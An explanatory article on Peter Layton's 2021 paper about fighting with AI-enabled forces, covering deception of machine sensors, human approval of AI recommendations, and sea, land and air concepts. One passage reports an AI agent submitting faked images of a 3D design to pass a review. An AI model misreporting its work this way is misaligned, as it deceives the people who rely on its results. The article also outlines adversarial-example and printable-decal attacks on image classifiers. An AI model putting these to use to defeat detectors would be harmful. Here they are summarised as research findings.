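# Peter Layton's "Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles" (2021) and its operational concepts

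## What is the paper, and what does it say AI changes in war?

*Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles* (2021) is a paper by the Australian defence analyst Peter Layton on how armed forces might fight once most of their equipment uses artificial intelligence (AI). The Australian Defence College published it in January 2021 as the fourth of its Joint Studies Papers. The 116-page paper sets out six operational concepts, which are general descriptions of how commanders would place, move and use forces in battle. There is one for defence and one for attack in each of three settings, which are sea, land and air. All six are based on Layton's claim that AI finds hidden things very well and that an enemy can deceive it, which he shortens to "find and fool".

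When the paper appeared, Layton was a group captain in the Royal Australian Air Force Reserve, a visiting fellow at Griffith University's Asia institute and an associate fellow of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank. He had also worked at the Pentagon on force structure, meaning what units and equipment a military should have. The views in the paper are his own, and a disclaimer at the front distinguishes them from Australian Government policy.

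Layton observes that most armed forces' AI plans are about how to research, buy and introduce the technology. He wanted to explore how to fight with it. He offers the concepts for others to criticise and rebuild, and suggests wargames or simulations as the next step. In the foreword, Group Captain Jerome Reid, the Defence Department's director of AI, likewise calls the paper a starting point for debate.

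### Scope and premises

Layton gives sea, land and air their own pairs of concepts and leaves joining them into one campaign to later work. He covers cyber and space only where they affect a fight in one of those three settings. He gives logistics limited attention and leaves out education, training and administration.

Another limit is that Layton describes what one's own side would do and leaves the contest between two forces using AI for later, although he expects an enemy to use AI for different purposes and to fight by different concepts. This matters because half of his argument concerns deception, and whether a deception works depends on how the enemy responds.

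Layton's argument starts with who develops the technology. During the Cold War, armed forces led technical development and could manage the pace of change. Companies with civilian customers lead in AI, so the market may determine when military equipment becomes obsolete. Layton treats AI as a general-purpose technology, comparable to electricity, that will spread through most military machines and to enemies too. Many algorithms are public and anyone can rent computing power, so he advises planners to assume that an adversary's AI is as good as their own or better. He cites Islamic State, which armed hobby drones, as an example of how far such access reaches. Hardware was a partial exception in 2021, when only a few firms in the United States, South Korea and Taiwan could design and make the most advanced chips, and US export controls aimed to keep China from mass-producing them.

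Layton concludes from this that AI will "enable the battlefield, not remake it" in the short to medium term, because a technology that improves many existing machines will first serve the ways of fighting that forces already have. He was bolder three years earlier in *Algorithmic Warfare* (Layton, 2018), a paper for the Royal Australian Air Force. That paper gave much the same account of the technology but concluded that intelligent machines were "set to remake our ways of war". Layton expected large numbers of cheap machines to return mass to the battlefield, and he thought combat might become too fast for people to follow.

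A month before Layton's 2021 paper appeared, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington published a less cautious view. It held that adjusting current concepts would not be enough against an equal opponent and that US forces needed "entirely new warfighting concepts" (CNAS 2020). The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Layton was forecasting what armed forces will do first, while the CNAS text was recommending what US forces should do. By 2026, official Australian language had gone further than Layton's. According to Harvey's *Artificial intelligence in the defence context*, that year's National Defence Strategy describes AI as already transforming war.

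Layton traces the existing Russian, Chinese and US ways of fighting to Soviet theorists of the years between the world wars. These theorists began to see the enemy as a deep system rather than a line of troops, with reserves, artillery, transport, supply and headquarters behind the front. They argued that striking front and rear at the same time would paralyse the system by preventing its parts from working together. Current Russian doctrine widens the target to the whole opposing state, stresses the period before open fighting, and includes manipulating enemy leaders into choices that suit Russia. Chinese doctrine uses the term "systems confrontation" and calls for disabling the enemy's critical functions through control of information and precise strikes. US doctrine concentrates on the opposing forces and aims to let any sensor pass a target to any weapon, across land, sea, air, cyber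 and space. Layton adds that data will now decide such contests, a role that military thinkers since the late 1990s had given to the communication links between units.

### Why finding comes first

Layton's central argument is that AI changes battle because of what machine learning can do. Older AI followed rules written by programmers, while machine learning derives its own rules from examples. After training on many photographs labelled "transport aircraft", an algorithm can pick out transport aircraft in new pictures. It does so quickly, and can search more material than any staff could watch. Layton wrote in 2018 that one US Air Force camera system for watching cities produced so much imagery that 20 analysts working around the clock could use only about a tenth of it.

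Small, cheap, low-power chips let a drone or a floating sensor analyse its own data and send back only what matters, which is known as edge computing. A force can then spread many such sensors, fixed and mobile, over an area the enemy may cross. If it does this before the fighting starts, it also builds up a record of how the area normally looks and sounds, so any movement stands out.

Hiding therefore gets harder. So does surviving, because once software has located and identified a force, precision weapons with a high chance of a kill can quickly follow. The same ability makes vehicles more autonomous, because a machine that can detect obstacles in its own camera images can steer itself. Layton thus sees AI's ability to find things as the basis for much else that it offers an armed force.

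Layton himself points out several weak links in this chain. Locating a target achieves nothing without a weapon in range. Decoys, jamming and other means can also fool the software. In RUSI's *The Artificial Intelligence Battlespace*, a short commentary on his own paper, Layton imagines thousands of seemingly valid targets of which only a few are real, and suggests that a "balance of confusion" might replace the balance of power. This is hard to reconcile with the longer paper's unqualified prediction that the battlefield "will become transparent". The outcome depends on how well detectors perform against decoys. In the chapter that makes the case, Layton reasons from the general properties of machine learning and gives no measurements of how often it finds, say, a camouflaged vehicle or a warship among merchant traffic.

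### Faster decisions and the commander's part

Layton expects AI to speed up decisions in war because it finds the enemy faster. He calls the gain "a result of AI's swift find capabilities, not a function of AI". A commander cannot order decisive action against an enemy whose position is unknown, so a shorter search brings the order sooner, even if deciding takes as long as before. Forecasts of the enemy's next move also depend on the search, since they start from where the enemy is now. Layton's explanation differs from a common view of military AI, in which software decides faster than people and the result is "hyperwar", combat at machine pace.

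Deception slows the search, so it also removes the speed. In the RUSI commentary, Layton expects short exchanges of fire separated by long quiet periods while each side works out which targets are real.

This is a useful correction, but too strong as a general rule. In missile defence, the hard part is often responding in the seconds left after detection, and Layton noted in 2018 that armed forces already use machines to respond automatically to such threats. Software also shortens tasks other than finding. Layton's own list of what AI does well includes planning, and in his proposed decision cycle, software issues the orders to other machines.

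He suggests that cycle as an alternative to the observe-orient-decide-act loop of John Boyd, a US Air Force officer and strategist. In Boyd's loop, a combatant observes what has happened, fits it into a picture of the situation, chooses a response and carries it out. The slower combatant ends up responding to a situation that has already passed. Machines may gather and pass on the information, but the commander forms the picture and chooses the response.

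Layton objects that the loop looks backwards, because nobody can observe an event until it has occurred. His alternative is "sense–predict–agree–act":

- AI senses the surroundings and locates the forces of both sides.
- AI predicts what the enemy might do and recommends a response.
- A human agrees.
- AI sends instructions directly to the machines on the battlefield, among them uncrewed vehicles, which are aircraft, ships, submarines or ground vehicles with nobody aboard.

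Sensing, like observing, covers only what has already happened, so the new element is prediction. Layton says the software can predict only if it has suitable digital models of both sides and enough data to feed them. Staff would have to build those models before the war, and the opponent would have every reason to hide how it plans to fight.

The human's role changes considerably. Boyd's commander frames the problem and works out the answer, while Layton's is given both and approves them. When he describes the cycle, Layton does not specify how long the person has to decide, what evidence they can inspect, or what happens if they refuse. Elsewhere in the paper he gives commanders more to do, including tactical innovation and directing forces, and it is unclear how that work fits into the "agree" step.

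The gap has become a practical one. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, considers a commander who approves an AI-recommended strike in a loop that lasts under 90 seconds. Its author finds no standard in published Australian doctrine that would apply to that commander. *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, from the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, says newer systems may lead to a similar arrangement, in which software would shape or even make battlefield decisions and people would be needed only for final approval.

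### Weaknesses and human control

Layton argues for keeping people involved mainly because of AI's weaknesses. He calls AI brittle, meaning that a minor change of context can defeat it. It also transfers poorly from one task to another. In 2018 he gave the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best player of the board game Go. It had learned on a standard-size board, and playing on another size would have required new training and changes to the code.

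AI also depends on its training data, which may differ from what it encounters in use. Training examples may be clearer than what a sensor delivers in the field, where an enemy or the weather can obscure part of the picture. War makes this worse because forces often fight in places for which little data exists, and the data they collect may be out of date before anyone can retrain the system on it. Even a system that starts out accurate becomes less so as the world diverges from its training data, which is called concept drift. Continuous retraining does not reliably solve this. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from the public on Twitter, began to post racist slang, and the company shut it down after 16 hours.

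The last weakness on the list is low explainability. Deep learning, which passes data through many layers of artificial neurons, gives accurate results, but engineers often cannot say why it gave a particular one. Layton reports that methods people can understand tend to be less accurate. He quotes Robert Work, a former US Deputy Secretary of Defense, who wanted to combine the two kinds of method. A crewless ship could follow hand-written rules of navigation and use machine learning only to tell a container ship from a sailing boat.

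Layton concludes from this that people cannot "set and forget" AI. They must monitor its outputs, update it, and supply the judgement under uncertainty that it lacks. He cites chess as evidence that mixed teams do better. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, wrote in 2010 that teams of a human and a machine had beaten even the strongest computers. Layton gave the details in the earlier paper. Two unremarkable players with three unremarkable computers won an open tournament in 2005, apparently because they had a better method of working with the machines. This is weak evidence for a claim about war. Chess has fixed rules and both players can see the whole board, and the result shows only that people added something to the software of 2005.

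How much control people keep is a separate choice, and Layton distinguishes three degrees. With a human in the loop, the system cannot take certain actions, such as firing, until a person authorises them. With a human on the loop, the system runs itself while a person watches and can stop it. Some missile defences, for example, fire unless somebody overrules them. With a human out of the loop, the system engages targets without authorisation and without telling anyone. This last arrangement predates machine learning; the US-designed Phalanx gun, which protects ships from missiles, had such a setting in the 1980s. The targets are no longer only missiles. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) describes Russian drones, beyond their operators' control, that killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

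The "agree" step puts Layton's cycle in the first category, with a human in the loop. Changing only the default setting, so that the system goes ahead unless someone objects in time, would move the cycle to the second category and make the commander a supervisor.

Some writers expect competition to push armed forces even further towards autonomy. *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) predicts that in wars after 2030, any military that insists on keeping humans in the loop, or even on the loop, will lose. Layton doubts this for a practical reason in the RUSI commentary. On a battlefield full of systems built to deceive machines, autonomous weapons would need continual human checking, so forces might gain more from unarmed autonomous systems.

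### The narrow-AI premise in 2026

The paper assumes narrow AI, which matches or exceeds people at particular tasks within one field. Layton defines general AI as equalling the full range of human performance at any task in any field. He sets it aside because it "appears to be several decades away".

He cites a survey for that estimate. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports 164 complete responses from people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018. The median respondent gave even odds that, within 32.5 years, a single broadly capable system could do 90% of the tasks people are paid for. For 99% of tasks, the figure was 50 years. "Several decades" fairly summarizes those midpoints but leaves out the spread. The median respondent also saw one chance in ten that the 90% system would arrive within 15 years, or by about 2033, and a military that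 plans decades ahead has reason to care about that chance. Nearly the same phrase also appears in *Algorithmic Warfare*, whose foreword is dated March 2018, before the survey took place.

General-purpose models have since improved quickly. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out many-step work, on real freelance projects from 23 fields, including architecture, audio production and data analysis. Human reviewers judge whether a paying client would accept the result. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1% by July 2026, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

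Other results show that leading models still fall short. The research organisation Epoch AI tried them on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave the two best models an average score of 65%. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported a later round with six models, none of which met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

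General AI in Layton's strict sense has therefore not arrived. But neither of his two categories fits well with a model that works across dozens of fields and fails at many tasks in each. The paper comes closest to describing such a model in a passage on "third-wave" AI, which would adapt to context, converse in ordinary language and need little supervision. This was then a research aim of the US defence agency DARPA, and Layton bases none of his argument on it.

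The argument about finding targets still holds after this change, because picking a vehicle out of clutter is a narrow task, and a more general model can only add to what a narrow one does. The premise that enemies will have AI too also holds. The warnings about sparse and misleading battlefield data mostly hold, because the 2026 tests measured work done at a computer and provide little evidence of how a sensor would perform in unfamiliar terrain with an enemy trying to deceive it.

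Layton's division of labour between people and machines is far more exposed to advances in AI. He gives humans the planning and creative work partly because AI cannot carry knowledge from one task to another, the limitation that has since weakened most. His expectation that AI will fit into existing concepts is also weaker now, because software that can draft a whole plan may change how a headquarters works as well as how well its sensors perform. Layton also argued in 2018 that people should stay in charge because only humans can bear responsibility, a reason that does not depend on their being better at the job.

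The "agree" step is then harder to do well. Ethan Mollick, a management professor who tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its release, calls it "almost" general AI for computer work. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he adds that its remaining failures are no longer simple errors and are harder to describe. In one such case, described in the July report on the Remote Labor Index, a model submitted faked images of a 3D design, and reviewers could discover this only by opening the design file and inspecting the geometry. An officer with 90 seconds to approve a strike would have no time for such a check.

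## How does Layton propose to fool an enemy's AI, and would it work?

Because AI makes hiding harder, a force has to protect itself by misleading the enemy about what it sees. Layton makes this point most clearly about war at sea, where he expects every warship captain to assume that the enemy probably knows where the ship is. Fooling the enemy may then become as vital as finding it, especially for the defender.

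The schemes in the paper serve three different aims:

- **Concealment** keeps the enemy's sensors from detecting a force at all.
- **Confusion** lets the enemy detect something but not identify it, so that a contact at sea could be a warship or a fishing boat.
- **Deception** gives the enemy commander a false belief. Layton describes it as reinforcing what the commander already expects and then doing something else.

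Deception requires the most from the enemy, who has to notice the decoy, mistake it for the real thing and draw the intended conclusion. A poor detector can spoil the plan by missing the decoy, so Layton wants several false clues planted at once. He admits that the effect is uncertain because nobody fully knows how the opposing commander thinks, but he recommends trying because the risk is low. Layton's shorter version for the Center for International Maritime Security, a naval policy group, describes the same scheme without mentioning this uncertainty.

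### Decoys at sea, on land and in the air

At sea, several uncrewed boats would leave port with a warship, each transmitting a rough copy of the ship's electronic emissions or sound. The enemy's picture of the ocean might then show several identical warships. To confuse the enemy, Layton would also use floats, gliders and underwater vehicles to fill an empty stretch of sea with contacts, so that the enemy could follow the real ships only briefly.

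The boats would have difficulty fooling navies with surveillance as good as Layton expects. He quotes William Williamson of the US Naval Postgraduate School, who expects navies to combine imagery, radar and radio signals, and to know within hours or even minutes when a ship has left port. A small boat that sounds like a destroyer will not look like one in a satellite photograph. The floats and gliders have an easier job, since they only need to add to the contacts an enemy must sort through. Many are too slow to pass for a warship under way. The Bluebottle, an Australian uncrewed boat that Layton lists among the available craft, makes 5 knots.

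Layton acknowledges that deception on land has to fool several kinds of sensor at once. The enemy may have cameras, microphones, seismic sensors and radio receivers in the same area. Camouflage, decoys and jamming have to mislead all of them consistently, as well as the software that combines their data, possibly until the war ends. He quotes the US Marine Corps' warning that "to be detected is to be targeted is to be killed". Small units that slip behind enemy lines would depend on mobile decoys that create false targets elsewhere. Layton also mentions a proposal to distract the enemy by dropping uncrewed ground vehicles from the air into its territory, where they would fight until their fuel and ammunition ran out.

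In the air, deception may need to last only as long as an attack. The defender's drones and ground vehicles would transmit false signals, and some of the vehicles would drive along roads to look like mobile missile launchers. More expensive drones would imitate fighters on patrol, in the hope that the attackers would expect heavy losses and turn back. An attacker can use the same methods. It would send decoy drones to lure the defending fighters, and the drones' noise could hide stealth aircraft. Stealth aircraft also flew with electronic warfare support in some earlier conflicts.

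Layton's most elaborate scheme protects air bases, which are too large to hide and cannot move. Precision weapons have made hardened aircraft shelters less useful, so he proposes several satellite airfields around each permanent base, built to last weeks or months. Aircraft would move constantly between them while decoys obscured where the aircraft were. The enemy would bomb empty airfields, using up missiles it could not replace in a short war or risking its own aircraft.

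In *AI-Enabled War-in-the-Air*, an article for the US Air Force's Air University, Layton argues that automation can remove most of the burden of providing each airfield with its own staff, fuel and spare parts, which is the old objection to dispersal. Driverless trucks would follow a crewed lead truck from the main base, robots would refuel and arm the aircraft, and engineers would manage the site remotely.

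The scheme works only if the aircraft move between airfields faster than the enemy can find and strike them, and Layton does not estimate how long either would take. Suppose all the aircraft are at one of five airfields. An enemy that does not know which one must attack all five or accept a one-in-five chance of choosing correctly. But if it sees the aircraft land and its missiles arrive before they leave, the four empty airfields would not have protected them. The defender has an advantage in detection because the dense field of ground sensors that could detect the sound of every take-off is on its own territory, while the attacker has to rely mostly on satellites and long-range drones. However, supply convoys would also show which airfield was in use, so the defender would probably need dummy convoys too.

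### Attacking sensors to help the decoys

In Layton's concept, a force that finds targets well will also find the enemy's sensors, and perhaps the centre where software combines their data. Attacking these with weapons, or by other means such as jamming, slows the enemy's search and allows more deception. Layton does not explain why it helps deception, but one reason is that a decoy has one less signature to copy for each type of sensor the enemy loses. For example, a boat that only sounds like a warship is more convincing once the enemy can no longer photograph it.

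Thousands of cheap sensors are poor targets for expensive missiles, so the data centre is the better choice, but it may lie far to the rear. A sudden loss of sensors in one sector also warns the enemy that something may be about to happen there. Layton thinks an attacker could also use cyberattacks to support deception. He concedes that the same weakness makes AI much less dependable at finding things, and this would apply to both sides.

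In the RUSI commentary, Layton imagines hundreds or thousands of surveillance systems and about as many systems for jamming and deception.

### Does fooling an algorithm take less effort than building one?

Layton says that it takes "considerably less" effort to fool an AI algorithm than to develop one. If so, the deceiver has a lasting advantage. His example is the range of methods private individuals can use to defeat face recognition. He gives no source for the comparison of effort. The research paper he cites soon afterwards supports a different point, that better training protects an algorithm more effectively than trying to detect false inputs.

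That research paper does show how cheap an attack can be under ideal conditions. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, attacked a network that reads handwritten digits. If the network F gives an image X the correct label, the attacker looks for the smallest change δ such that F(X + δ) gives a chosen wrong label. The method has three steps:

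1. Calculate how much each of the network's outputs would change if each pixel changed.
2. Rank the pixels by how strongly they push the answer towards the wrong label.
3. Alter the highest-ranked pixels until the network gives that label.

The attack succeeded 97% of the time and changed an average of about 4% of the pixels in each image (roughly 32 of 784). Each altered image took less than a second to produce, and people still read the digits correctly.

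Papernot and colleagues knew the network's structure and all its internal values, and they edited each image after it was taken. But an army trying to hide a truck would seldom have the enemy's software. It can change only the truck, and must do so before knowing from what height and angle, and in what light, a camera will see it.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured how much difference this makes. They designed patterns that an ordinary printer could reproduce and that would fit on a vehicle's roof, then added them to simulated aerial images. As a control, they tested other objects of the same size, because anything placed on a roof hides part of the vehicle.

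The patterns had almost no effect on object detectors, the programs that draw a box around each vehicle. At best, they raised the share of vehicles a detector lost by 2.6 percentage points over the control. Their effect on programs that label every pixel varied much more, and the share lost by one of them rose by almost 60 points. The pattern succeeded against 12.7% of the vehicles on the pixel-labelling model that the researchers had used to design it, compared with 8.2% for a plain grey square.

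The pattern worked far less often from farther away because the camera could no longer resolve its fine detail. With the camera looking almost straight down at the vehicles, the pattern succeeded 69% of the time from heights of 19 to 30 metres and 3.6% of the time from 50 to 63 metres.

Another experiment, by Shrestha and colleagues, is directly relevant to Layton's claim about effort. They designed a separate printable pattern for each of 24 images, and all 24 worked. A single pattern meant for every vehicle and viewpoint worked on 42% of the same images. Fooling an algorithm is therefore easy when the attacker knows exactly which image the algorithm will process, but much harder when one pattern has to work for a whole fleet.

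Results outside simulation are mixed. Shrestha and colleagues put printed patterns on two model vehicles and photographed them 24 times with the patterns and 24 times without. They detected no effect, but the test was too small to rule out a success rate as high as 13%, slightly more than the simulation had predicted. One earlier study they review placed patterns on and near real cars and found that the attack also worked outside simulation. Another found the attack substantially harder to carry out than previous research had suggested.

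Military image recognition also has trouble when nobody is trying to deceive it. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, tested eight families of public detectors on footage of people, civilian vehicles and armoured vehicles, including T-72 tanks. The footage, shot in France and Norway with rain, snow and trees in the way, was not public, so no detector could have trained on it. The best came close to 30% in average precision, which rewards finding every object and penalises false alarms. All struggled with small objects seen from the air. Extra training on civilian drone footage improved their results on aerial footage but worsened them on footage taken from the ground.

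This gives some support to Layton's claim, since it shows that building a good detector is expensive. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images is still crucial, and such images are scarce. The results also suggest that ordinary concealment, such as distance and tree cover, still works against an enemy who relies on public software. A major power with its own archive of images would probably build better detectors.

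### Copying a signature, and what retraining can do

Most of Layton's schemes do not depend on a weakness of machine learning. The roof patterns do, because they exploit peculiarities of particular algorithms, and a person looking at the same picture would still see a truck. But a boat that transmits a warship's radar signal reproduces the evidence itself, so it could also fool a human operator who had only that signal to go on. AI moves and coordinates the decoys, which makes an old method cheaper and more flexible. Layton bases the "fool" half of his argument on AI's lack of robustness, but the decoys could also work against a robust detector.

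This also affects how long a trick will last. An enemy that captures some decoys, or records their signals, can retrain its software to recognise them. Retraining can stop a pattern that exploits one algorithm's mistakes, but it helps against a copied signature only if the copy differs from the original. Layton's copies would differ, since he calls the boats' transmissions "noisy" and expects the air decoys' signals to vary in quality. Their owner could improve the decoys, but each improvement adds to the cost, and a decoy that matches a warship in every respect would cost about as much as the warship.

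Retraining an AI takes time that forces may not have in war, so a new decoy may work well for a while and then lose its value. Layton seems to expect this on land, where he says deception must be innovative as well as sophisticated. That is much harder to achieve for a whole war than for a single air raid.

Software can now produce false evidence without any physical decoy. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) discusses synthetic pictures that appear to show HIMARS, a US rocket launcher, at a chosen place. An opponent might misjudge where the launchers are or how many exist. The method works on an enemy who relies on other people's pictures, but an enemy who sends a drone to the place will see that the launcher isn't there.

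### Decoys in war

Layton's main evidence from combat is a single sentence about the 1999 Kosovo war, in which decoys "appeared successful" against guided weapons. He infers that decoys are still useful, but he does not say how many weapons they drew or how many real targets survived because of them. People chose the targets in that war, with the help of cameras and other sensors, so Kosovo is evidence that decoys can fool human observers. It also supports the view that a good copy can work without exploiting a flaw in machine learning. It cannot show how modern software that compares data from several kinds of sensor would have classified the same decoys.

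Layton's other case involves a machine, the Phalanx ship-defence gun, although it is an older one that followed written rules. It has fired in combat only once with a human on the loop, when it shot at a cloud of chaff instead of the incoming missile. Layton takes this as another reason to keep people involved, but it also suggests a drawback of his own proposals. Chaff is metallic strips that ships release to protect themselves by misleading radar, so the gun was probably fooled by a decoy from its own side. A force that surrounds itself with thousands of false targets would have to make sure that its own automatic weapons could recognise them.

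## How would AI-enabled forces fight at sea, on land and in the air?

Decoys can protect a force but cannot stop an invasion or win ground. For those tasks, Layton sets out a general defence and a general attack, then adapts both to sea, land and air.

The defender has time to prepare, so it sets up a field of cheap sensors before the war. Uncrewed vehicles patrol the area and replace any sensors the enemy destroys. Software forecasts the enemy's moves and ranks the targets. Once commanders approve, long-range guns, missiles or attack drones open fire, and the area becomes a no-go zone. Nobody has to control the vehicles one by one, so the radio links carry much less traffic.

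The attacker chooses the time and place. Because the defender has to cover a long front, the attacker can mass uncrewed vehicles against one part of it, accept heavy losses among them and force a gap. A large force moving through that gap would be easy to find, so Layton proposes sending in many small, fast units of people and machines, linked to each other and to headquarters. They travel separately and gather to attack.

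Layton admits two problems with this attack. First, the units might not survive, because they have light armour at best and a larger enemy force could trap them. They would have to keep moving and keep the enemy uncertain of where they were. Second, they would need resupply deep in hostile territory, which has usually come by air. Uncrewed vehicles might deliver supplies at an agreed time and place, and distant artillery could do some of the units' firing. He is particularly worried about evacuating the wounded.

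The units need radio to fight as one force, but enemy sensors can detect each transmission. Layton wants the units to be both connected and hidden but does not explain how this would work.

### War at sea

At sea, many of the sensors would float. Layton's main example is Ocean of Things, a DARPA programme to scatter thousands of small floats that detect and identify passing ships and report periodically by satellite. The floats cost about US$500 each when bought in lots of 50,000, or about US$25 million per lot. They last about a year, so a navy would have to keep buying them to maintain a permanent field.

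Layton would combine the floats' reports with data from underwater gliders, patrol drones and small satellites, some of which locate ships by their radio signals. Together they would form a "digital ocean", a three-dimensional picture of a stretch of sea in nearly real time. He considers this difficult for whole oceans but practical, with current and near-term technology, for smaller areas such as the South China Sea. A ship making 25 knots covers about 46 kilometres in an hour, so even a good picture goes out of date quickly, and a missile still needs its own guidance to find the ship at the end of its flight.

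The digital ocean would challenge a basic rule of naval tactics. Wayne Hughes, who wrote a leading book on the subject, advised commanders to "attack effectively first". Warships carry great firepower but rely on delicate electronics, so even a small missile can put a ship out of action for months. The fleet that lands the first effective salvo therefore faces a weaker reply. Hughes thought defence at sea was useful only for gaining time to attack. Layton suggests that once captains must assume the enemy can see them, the rule may become "defend effectively first".

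Better surveillance alone does not justify putting defence first. If each fleet knows where the other is, the one with longer-ranged missiles can still fire first, and Hughes's reasons for doing so still apply. Putting defence first makes sense only if a fleet has a good chance of surviving the opening salvo.

Layton describes three ways to improve that chance:

- Ships can cluster and pool their defences, so that missiles from several directions do not overwhelm one of them. Software would assign the defensive weapons while a person watched and could intervene. If the missiles became too many or too fast, the software would act alone.
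- Ships can scatter, so that an attack on one does not endanger the rest. They would share radar data, and one ship could fire at a target that only another could detect. Delays in passing the data limit how far apart they can be.
- A fleet can defend in depth, chiefly against submarines. Relocatable underwater sensors and gliders towing sonar would watch the approaches. Closer in, uncrewed vessels would send out sound pulses while the crewed warships listened silently for the echoes.

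Layton does not choose among these options, but he notes that the digital ocean may remove a main reason for scattering ships, which was to make them harder to target.

Layton's attack begins with the same defence, because the fleet has to survive long enough to reach a firing position. It then uses three ships. A stealthy uncrewed ship goes furthest forward to find targets. Behind it, a small crewed warship receives the data and relays it to a large crewed missile ship, which stays well back. Layton expects heavy jamming near the enemy fleet, and two short links are more likely to work than one long one. The uncrewed ship reports where the targets are but does not guide the missiles in flight, so the system can tolerate some delay. If the link to the missile ship fails, the small warship can fire a few missiles of its own.

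The relay ship's crew faces the greatest risk. The ship has to transmit to work as a relay, and by Layton's own reasoning the enemy probably knows its position.

Layton also shortens Hughes's rule for the attacker to "attack effectively". Decoys may draw missiles away from real ships, and a warship that has used up its missiles generally has to return to a distant port to reload. The success of decoys seems to conflict with the digital ocean, in which ships are easy to locate. Both can be true if sensors detect nearly everything at sea but cannot tell which contacts are warships. The advantage would then go to the fleet that identified the real ships first, which is close to Hughes's original rule.

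### War on land

Armies have to balance protection, mobility and firepower. Layton bases his land defence on "interchangeability warfare", which favours protection and firepower over mobility. The defending force stays in a central position and relies on long-range weapons instead of movement to strike the enemy, whether or not the enemy is advancing. An army preparing an offensive has to build up large supply depots, which show where it means to attack, so the defender can work out where to put its sensors.

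Layton cites a Russian strike near Zelenopillya, about 10 kilometres inside Ukraine, on 11 July 2014 as evidence of the growing power of long-range fire. At around 4:20 am, small drones appeared over a column of Ukraine's 24th Mechanised Brigade. Some 40 salvos of rockets followed. Within five minutes they had destroyed the equipment of two understrength battalions, killed about 30 soldiers and injured several hundred.

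The strike shows what drones and massed rockets can do together, but Layton does not report that AI played any part in it. He expects AI to shorten the kill chain, the series of steps from detecting a target to striking it. Russian forces took 12 to 15 minutes to complete those steps in Ukraine, but reportedly only three or four in later exercises with networked sensors and rule-based command software. In a US Army trial in Germany, one program found targets in satellite data and another matched them to weapons, which cut a process of minutes or hours to a few seconds. The faster times come from exercises and a trial, so they give little indication of how long the search would take against an enemy using the decoys Layton recommends.

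Artillery cannot hold ground by itself, so the defence also needs troops. Layton places them in three zones:

- In the nearest, the zone of advantage, friendly fire outweighs the enemy's and large units can gather.
- In the contested zone, both sides can deliver effective fire, so everyone has to spread out.
- In the zone of vulnerability, furthest away, the enemy has the heavier fire and can concentrate its forces more easily.

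Small units would work in the outer two zones with drones and ground robots. Layton cites early assessments that a platoon equipped this way could control about 75 square kilometres instead of one. In 2020, each of the US Army's experimental robotic combat vehicles needed two remote operators and had trouble with ditches and potholes. One person was expected to control 12 of them by 2035.

The zones form rings around a support hub, which holds the ammunition and maintains the robots. If the enemy destroys the hub, many of the robots will soon stop working, because they cannot repair themselves. Layton would protect the hub with several layers of defence, including jamming, lasers and perhaps missile interceptors. It would still be a large target that is hard to move, on a battlefield where hiding is difficult.

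Defence may also fail to end the war, since an enemy can accept its losses and keep attacking. Layton's offensive therefore sends small units through the front to get behind the enemy's hubs and cut off their fuel and other supplies. Robots would stage diversions or attack in swarms to help the units get through. If this worked, the enemy's forward troops would collapse. Layton cites small units in Ukraine that penetrated up to 200 kilometres as a precedent. This makes deep raids plausible, but he gives no figures for the units' losses or for the supplies they stopped.

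### War in the air

Air forces already watch for attackers with radar chains and radar aircraft. Layton would add large numbers of cheap passive sensors, which transmit nothing but detect an aircraft's noise, heat, radio signals or radar. Each would be weak, but several hundred together might track an aircraft, perhaps in three dimensions. To avoid them, an attacking pilot would have to switch off the aircraft's radar and data links. The sensors would also need to be spread in depth, because a pilot can reduce what the sensors ahead detect but may still expose the aircraft's sides and rear to others.

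Drones would then intercept the attackers, and many would not need weapons. An unarmed drone could start a dogfight, forcing the attacking pilot to manoeuvre and burn fuel needed for the long flight home. Or it could follow the attacker and continuously broadcast the attacker's position. Arming drones would complicate their design, require dependable communications and raise questions under the law of armed conflict. Small drones could take off from launchers and land by parachute, so they would not need the satellite airfields that Layton proposes for crewed aircraft.

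Some history supports disrupting a raid instead of destroying it. Horwood, MacKay and Price report in *Concentration and Asymmetry in Air Combat* that in the 1982 Falklands War, Argentine pilots often dropped their bombs and turned back when a patrol of just two British Harriers was detected. But the Harriers were armed, and pilots might ignore the drones once the enemy learned that most were harmless, unless the defender mixed in some armed ones. A drone that broadcasts an attacker's position is useful even if pilots ignore it.

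The first task in an offensive is to map the enemy's integrated air defence system, its network of radars, missiles, guns and fighters under one command. Layton would send drones near or into the enemy's airspace to provoke a response. When the radars switch on and the fighters take off, the drones record their signals and locations. They must send this information back at once, because they may not return. A few crewed aircraft would then attack alongside many drones, some gathering information and others acting as decoys.

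Layton is reluctant to have armed drones carry out the attack. The enemy will move its missile launchers and change its signals, so the map will never be fully correct, and AI copes badly with such changes. Controlling the drones remotely would require fast, uninterrupted long-distance communications, which he thinks it unwise to rely on under enemy jamming. Jamming could also disrupt the reconnaissance drones, although sending a short report is easier than maintaining continuous control.

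Layton also questions the term "loyal wingman", a common name for a drone that accompanies a crewed fighter. A human wingman looks out for the other pilot and warns of a surprise attack. He thought the AI of 2021 could carry out an assigned task, such as distracting an enemy fighter, but could not provide that kind of mutual support. In his concept, the fighter's crew sends each drone on a specific job and approves any target it fires at.

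### What numbers are worth

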